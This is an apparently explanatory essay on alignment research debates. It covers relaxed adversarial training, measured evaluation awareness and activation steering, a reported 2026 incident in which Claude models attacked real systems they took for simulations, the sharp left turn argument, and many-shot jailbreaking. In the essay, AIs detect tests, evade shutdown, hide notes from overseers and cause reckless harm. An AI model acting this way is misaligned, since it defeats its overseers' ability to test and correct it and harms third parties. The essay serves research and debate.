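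Relaxed adversarial training tries to get round this by setting the AI's internal state as though the AI had already seen the evidence and believed it. In the notation used earlier, the search moves from inputs to internal states:

min over *θ* of ( max over *h* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *h*) )

Here *h* is an internal state and *S* is the set of states the adversary may impose. The developers might find the pattern of activity that represents "the auditors have gone", impose it while the AI handles an ordinary invoice, and check whether it steals the money. If it does, they correct it with gradient descent as before.

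If *S* is too large, it includes states that no real situation could cause, and training is partly wasted on preventing things that would never happen. If it is too small, it may leave out the state the AI would actually be in on the day it defects. The developers must also know which pattern means "the auditors have gone", which is a question about what the AI knows, so building this kind of adversary already requires part of a solution to ELK.

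Current models often recognise tests, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it in Claude Opus 4.6 by turning the activations at 50 random points in each response into text, and counting the response if any of the 50 texts mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the responses themselves never mentioned the suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

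These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure the true level of suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a very long response.

The same researchers tried both ways of making a test seem real. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, for example turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

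They also changed the model's internal state. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not, then pushed the activations along that difference. Pushing away from "this is a test" by about a tenth of an activation's typical size lowered measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way raised it on all six. These results show a change in what the reader detects, but the plan would also need the model to behave as it would in deployment.

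A smaller experiment did change behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They took the text that described its internal state, replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to adjust the model's state at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is close to what relaxed adversarial training requires, since the researchers wrote down a belief and the model acted on it. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

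### Mistaking the real world for a test

Soares and Greenblatt worried about an AI that behaves well because it thinks it is in a test. In 2026, AI models did damage by making the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

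An adversary that only makes tests look real would miss this failure, because these models did harm while treating the real world as a test. The adversary would also have to search for that confusion. The objective would have to penalise an AI for attacking a system without first making sure it is simulated, even in exercises where the attack harms nobody.

A reporter might not have helped much either. If a model had convinced itself that a company's server was part of the exercise, a direct translator would have answered that the server wasn't real, because it reports what the model believes. Overseers would have had to ask what evidence the model had seen and judge it themselves.

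## Whether abilities will outgrow the training that shaped them

Soares would expect Greenblatt's plan to fail even if the reporter stayed honest and the adversary could make any test convincing. He thinks gradient descent can correct only what it reaches, and he suspects it will not be the main source of new ability near the end.

He has human history in mind. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools and their descendants make nuclear weapons. Nearly all of that gain came from knowledge that people worked out and taught to each other. If natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, then the human equivalent of training produced a brain that could learn, but little of what people later learned to do.

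The same could happen to the payments AI. After its training ends, it might read the banking law of forty countries, keep notes on what it learns, and work out a way of moving money that appeared in no training case. Gradient descent did not teach it this method and never corrected how it would use it. The plan's third assumption, that most gains come from something like gradient descent, excludes this case.

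### Why ability would carry over and good conduct would not

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes the sharp left turn as the point when an AI starts to work well in areas far beyond its training, well enough to reshape the world in ways that humans can but chimpanzees cannot. He predicts that its alignment will not carry over to those areas along with its abilities. The AI does not have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

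His explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, just as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. He calls this an "attractor well", because a system that has learned some of these lessons tends to learn more. But these lessons do not determine the AI's goals. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it may leave a slightly wrong goal in place as long as that goal produces the right behaviour in training. Better reasoning can also undo good habits. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if nobody switches it off, so as its reasoning improves, it has a stronger motive to get round a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

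Natural selection is Soares's one real example. It favoured animals that passed on their genes, but did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, because they could not have understood genes. When humans finally did understand, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, which nobody was supervising. He would expect humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction to stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

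Quintin Pope, commenting on Soares's July post, preferred to look at how individual people acquire their values. Evolution shaped the brain's rewards and how it learns, and each person's values developed from these and from experience. Values have formed this way billions of times, while humans evolved only once. Pope argued that somebody who grew up fond of dogs would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out after becoming enormously powerful. That seems right, but nobody has gained that much power, so Pope is extrapolating too.

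Soares admits that his view is inconvenient to test. He expects AIs to behave well until the sharp left turn, so he does not count their good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a turn might also do so, although he could not say in advance which levels. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two researchers whom Soares had also represented with an imaginary speaker, wrote their own replies. Shah agreed that the plans he favours do little about a sharp left turn, but he thought the turn unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

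### Christiano's four other sources of ability

In his reply to Soares, Christiano listed four sources of ability other than gradient descent that could threaten ARC's plans, and explained why he thought none of them was fatal.

An AI might search internally, trying out hypotheses or courses of action and keeping the ones that work. Christiano thinks that aligning this search is very similar to aligning gradient descent, except that developers cannot do it directly and would have to train the AI to do it. Training must therefore reward the AI for aligning its search, and must be able to find an aligned search nearly as easily as an unaligned one. ARC tentatively thought that its work on matching a model's concepts to human ones would provide the right reward, if that work succeeded. Christiano could say little about how easily training would find an aligned search until ARC had a clearer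 scheme.

Something like natural selection might also happen inside the AI. Patterns of thought that are good at gaining influence could come to control its behaviour, even if the AI never predicted they would be useful, much as an ideology can spread among people it does not benefit. Christiano considered this trickier because the AI has less control over the process. In an extreme case, a large enough network might be dangerous before any training, because patterns of activity compete within it. One remedy would be for the AI to run deliberate searches that outperform the accidental ones. He thought this looked tough but not obviously impossible, and gave it low priority because it was remote from existing systems.

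The AI might also reason about how to think better. Christiano hopes that an aligned AI will try to think in an aligned way. He applies this to Soares's example, arguing that if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe and had deliberately steered their culture, they would have built one that produced more DNA.

Finally, the AI might invent new algorithms that bring their own alignment problems, as humans are doing by building AI. Christiano agrees that this is a real problem, but he thinks an aligned AI would see it as one too and try to solve it. He would treat such an AI as people treat future generations, who will face their own difficulties and whom we can only set up to succeed. AI would make both the new problems and their solutions arrive faster.

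Greenblatt's answers on self-directed thinking and new algorithms both assume that the AI already has good intentions when its abilities begin to grow. Soares expects that it will only have acted as if it did, much as our ancestors spread their genes without caring about them. So they disagree about what training instills in an AI as well as about what happens later.

### Whether anyone can describe the danger precisely

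Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had not described the turn concretely enough for anyone to check. ARC writes down specific abilities that would extend far beyond training, such as an accurate causal model of the world, longer chains of logical deduction, or learning by trial and error in a new environment. It then asks whether a given alignment method would extend as far, and lists any gaps as problems. Christiano guessed that Soares was doing something similar more informally and had made a mistake, but he could not tell because Soares did his thinking in private.

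John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in Soares's dialogues, was the commenter who had suggested that finding a faithful concrete version might be the hard part. He thought that similar obstacles keep turning up in different strategies, and that researchers should try to state precisely what those obstacles have in common, meanwhile mostly ignoring strategies that don't address them. He compared Christiano to someone who claims not to know whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is finished. He also thought that Christiano's method would produce plans that overlook dangers nobody has thought of.

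Christiano answered with an imaginary argument about cryptography. A cryptographer wants to prevent attacks in which somebody secretly sits between two people and intercepts their messages, and proposes a better way of distributing keys. A sceptic objects that the real problem is that security is hard, and that the cryptographer is ignoring unknown risks. Christiano admitted that this was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view, and that better keys would not solve security. But he thought people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks. He was happy to look for a deeper pattern once there were examples to learn from, but he thought existing alignment strategies already fail for more basic reasons than a sharp left turn.

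Cryptographers, however, can repair a broken system and learn from the attack. Soares thinks humanity would probably kill itself by accident within a few years of having AGI unless somebody used that time to end the danger, so AI researchers might not get to learn from many failures.

Another commenter did offer Christiano a concrete example, a language model whose weights no longer change, connected to a simple program that gives it goals and a place to store text. The model writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results, and uses its notes to write better instructions for itself. The commenter compared it to an immortal scientist with a poor memory who is trapped in an escape room and keeps notes on every puzzle and loophole, written in code in case the room's designer reads them. The whole system could become far more capable without any further gradient descent, and a reporter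 trained on the original model could fail to keep up.

In the notation used earlier, the notes are part of the input *x*. An ideal adversary searches every possible input, so it would find any notes that lead the AI to misbehave, and gradient descent would correct the AI before it wrote them. A real adversary cannot write the notes that a very capable AI will have produced after a year of research. If the AI's learning also changes its internal numbers *θ*, even the ideal adversary's result no longer applies, because the adversary tested a different network.

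People at ARC were not sure the sharp left turn had much to do with ELK. One commenter, writing on ARC's behalf, said ELK was meant as an ingredient in outer alignment, while the turn seemed to be mostly an inner alignment problem. Another thought the turn mattered to ELK too, because it might keep a reporter's honesty on questions people can answer from extending to questions they cannot. This commenter was frustrated that they could never determine whether Soares and Yudkowsky would still be pessimistic if a single mistake by the AI could do little harm. The distinction between inner and outer alignment matters less for Greenblatt's plan, which uses ELK for inner alignment as well.

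### Learning that builds on itself

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gave a more precise account of what might cause such a turn. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on those. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do all of this by itself could go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge.

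An AI can easily pick out good ideas when something outside it can judge them perfectly. The chess program AlphaZero could improve by playing because the rules determine who has won, and software such as Lean can check a formal proof. But humans built mathematics without Lean, by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together, and they use the same sense in law and military strategy. Byrnes did not deny that language models had some of this judgment in early 2025, but he thought they lacked a way to build on it, because a model could keep a new insight only within the text it was working on, unless its developers trained it again.

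This gives a clearer reason why ability might extend further than good conduct. An AI that learns this way keeps changing its own situation, because every discovery gives it new options. Experiments and logic still work there, but the AI has no comparable way to check whether its goals are still the ones its developers intended.

Pope and others argue the reverse, that alignment should extend further than ability, because it is easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. For example, someone can oppose making a terrible plague without knowing how to make one. Byrnes replies that the question is whether the AI's own motives survive repeated changes in its ideas and options. He imagines a designer called Ev who gives humans a taste for sweet food, leaves for 100,000 years, and comes back to find ice cream and Coca-Cola. Byrnes thinks it is an important difference that developers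 can supervise an AI far more closely than Ev supervised humans. But he expects people to build AIs that work with less and less supervision, and he is mostly pessimistic. He also thinks the change will probably take longer than a single training run.

A commenter on his review was more hopeful, citing estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated that the computation needed for a model's initial training rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling the accuracy would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. He estimated that improving a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer is even less efficient, since steady progress takes exponentially more computation. The commenter concluded that abilities would grow slowly enough for developers to fix each generation's faults. Byrnes replied that he had in mind a different kind of progress from that of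 language models, which improved because people gave them more data and better training. He meant progress like that of humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains.

Some of the evidence has changed since Byrnes wrote his review. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without software such as Lean to check them. These models could evidently tell good steps from bad ones as they worked, without outside feedback. But such results do not show what a model learned in training and what it worked out while running, or whether it can keep building on its own discoveries.

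*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that an AI's behavior can change without further training. The researchers filled models' prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asked a harmful question. A few of these conversations had little effect, but after hundreds the models often answered.

Reading the conversations was enough to override restraint the models had learned in training. This is a milder version of what Soares fears, but not a sharp left turn, because the conversations did not cause a leap in ability. Greenblatt's adversary could easily produce such prompts, because developers can write the conversations themselves. Correcting the behaviour was harder, because training a model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples the attack needed.

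### How exact an AI's motives need to be

Soares returned to the argument from evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that the drives may well be strange but doubts that catastrophe follows.

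If an AI were to reshape the whole future according to its own goals, even a small error in those goals could be disastrous. Carlsmith instead wants an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. People can rely on an image classifier for many purposes even though it makes some mistakes that no person would make. Similarly, the payments AI could have very odd reasons for leaving the money alone, as long as they held up in every situation where it could actually take the money.

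He also sees a difference from evolution, which could not give early humans the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. This makes the concepts more likely to shape the AI's goals, though an AI can understand honesty without being honest.

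Carlsmith thinks people who count an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence of danger should also count its good behaviour there as evidence of safety. By that standard, the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 count somewhat against his view. However, they were pursuing their assigned tasks, and he had already noted that current AIs mostly misbehave for reasons like this rather than in pursuit of alien goals.

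His argument supports the limited aim of Greenblatt's plan, which asks only that the AI avoid catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. But it does not give developers a way to ensure that an AI's refusals will hold the first time it has a real chance to seize power. Carlsmith says strange motives make it harder to predict whether they will, and he thinks relying on such AIs once they are smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

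### A statement both sides might accept

Soares also proposed a statement that he, Greenblatt and Christiano might all accept while disagreeing about the facts. It sets out conditions under which plans of Christiano's kind, including Greenblatt's, would offer little hope:

- **A:** Gradient descent on a robust objective cannot quickly and easily bring the goals of early AGIs close enough to the intended ones.
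- **B:** Humanity's survival depends on using early AGIs in high-stakes situations unlike their training.
- **C:** Adversarial training cannot stop early AGIs from telling deployment from training.
- **D:** An AGI can easily recognise the decisions that matter most, for example because one of them offers it the universe on a platter.
- **E:** Early AGIs can gain significant new abilities outside their training distribution by some means other than more gradient descent.

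The statement then reads:

If A or (B and (C or D)) or E, the plans offer little hope.

Either A or E would be enough on its own. C and D count only together with B, presumably because an AI that waits for its chance is much less dangerous if its early uses never give it a good one. E is the condition closest to the sharp left turn.

Some invented probabilities show how much depends on E. Let A have a probability of 0.3, B 0.5, C 0.6, D 0.3 and E 0.4, and suppose that they are all independent. The chance that C or D holds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72, and the chance that B holds as well is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The chance that at least one sufficient condition holds is then

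1 − (0.7 × 0.64 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

or about 73%. If E falls to 0.1, the result is 1 − (0.7 × 0.64 × 0.9), or about 60%. Even somebody who thinks a sharp left turn unlikely would therefore need separate reasons to reject A and the combination of B with C or D.

The conditions are probably not independent. An AI that understands its training well enough to resist correction may also be good at telling when training is over. If A, E and the combination involving B usually held together, the total would be lower than 73%, and could be as low as 40%, the probability of E alone.

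The statement also doesn't imply that the plan will work if conditions A to E are all false. None of them concerns whether anyone can solve ELK, so the plan could still fail for lack of an honest reporter.

Soares understood Greenblatt to tentatively agree with the statement and Christiano to disagree. Soares does not give Christiano's reasons, but the reply about the four other sources of ability suggests one. Christiano thinks an AI might well improve by means other than gradient descent, but that methods like ARC's could cope with this, so he has no reason to accept that E alone would leave little hope.

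A commenter, apparently Greenblatt since he described what he had earlier told Soares, later endorsed only the narrower claim that "this specific plan" would be much less likely to work if the conditions held. Even if he were quite confident that they did, he thought work on various parts of the plan would still be a good bet. Soares agrees that building a reporter that can withstand a superintelligent opponent and keeping an AI from working out that it is in deployment are real alignment problems. But he thinks they are the wrong ones to attack, partly because they are so difficult.
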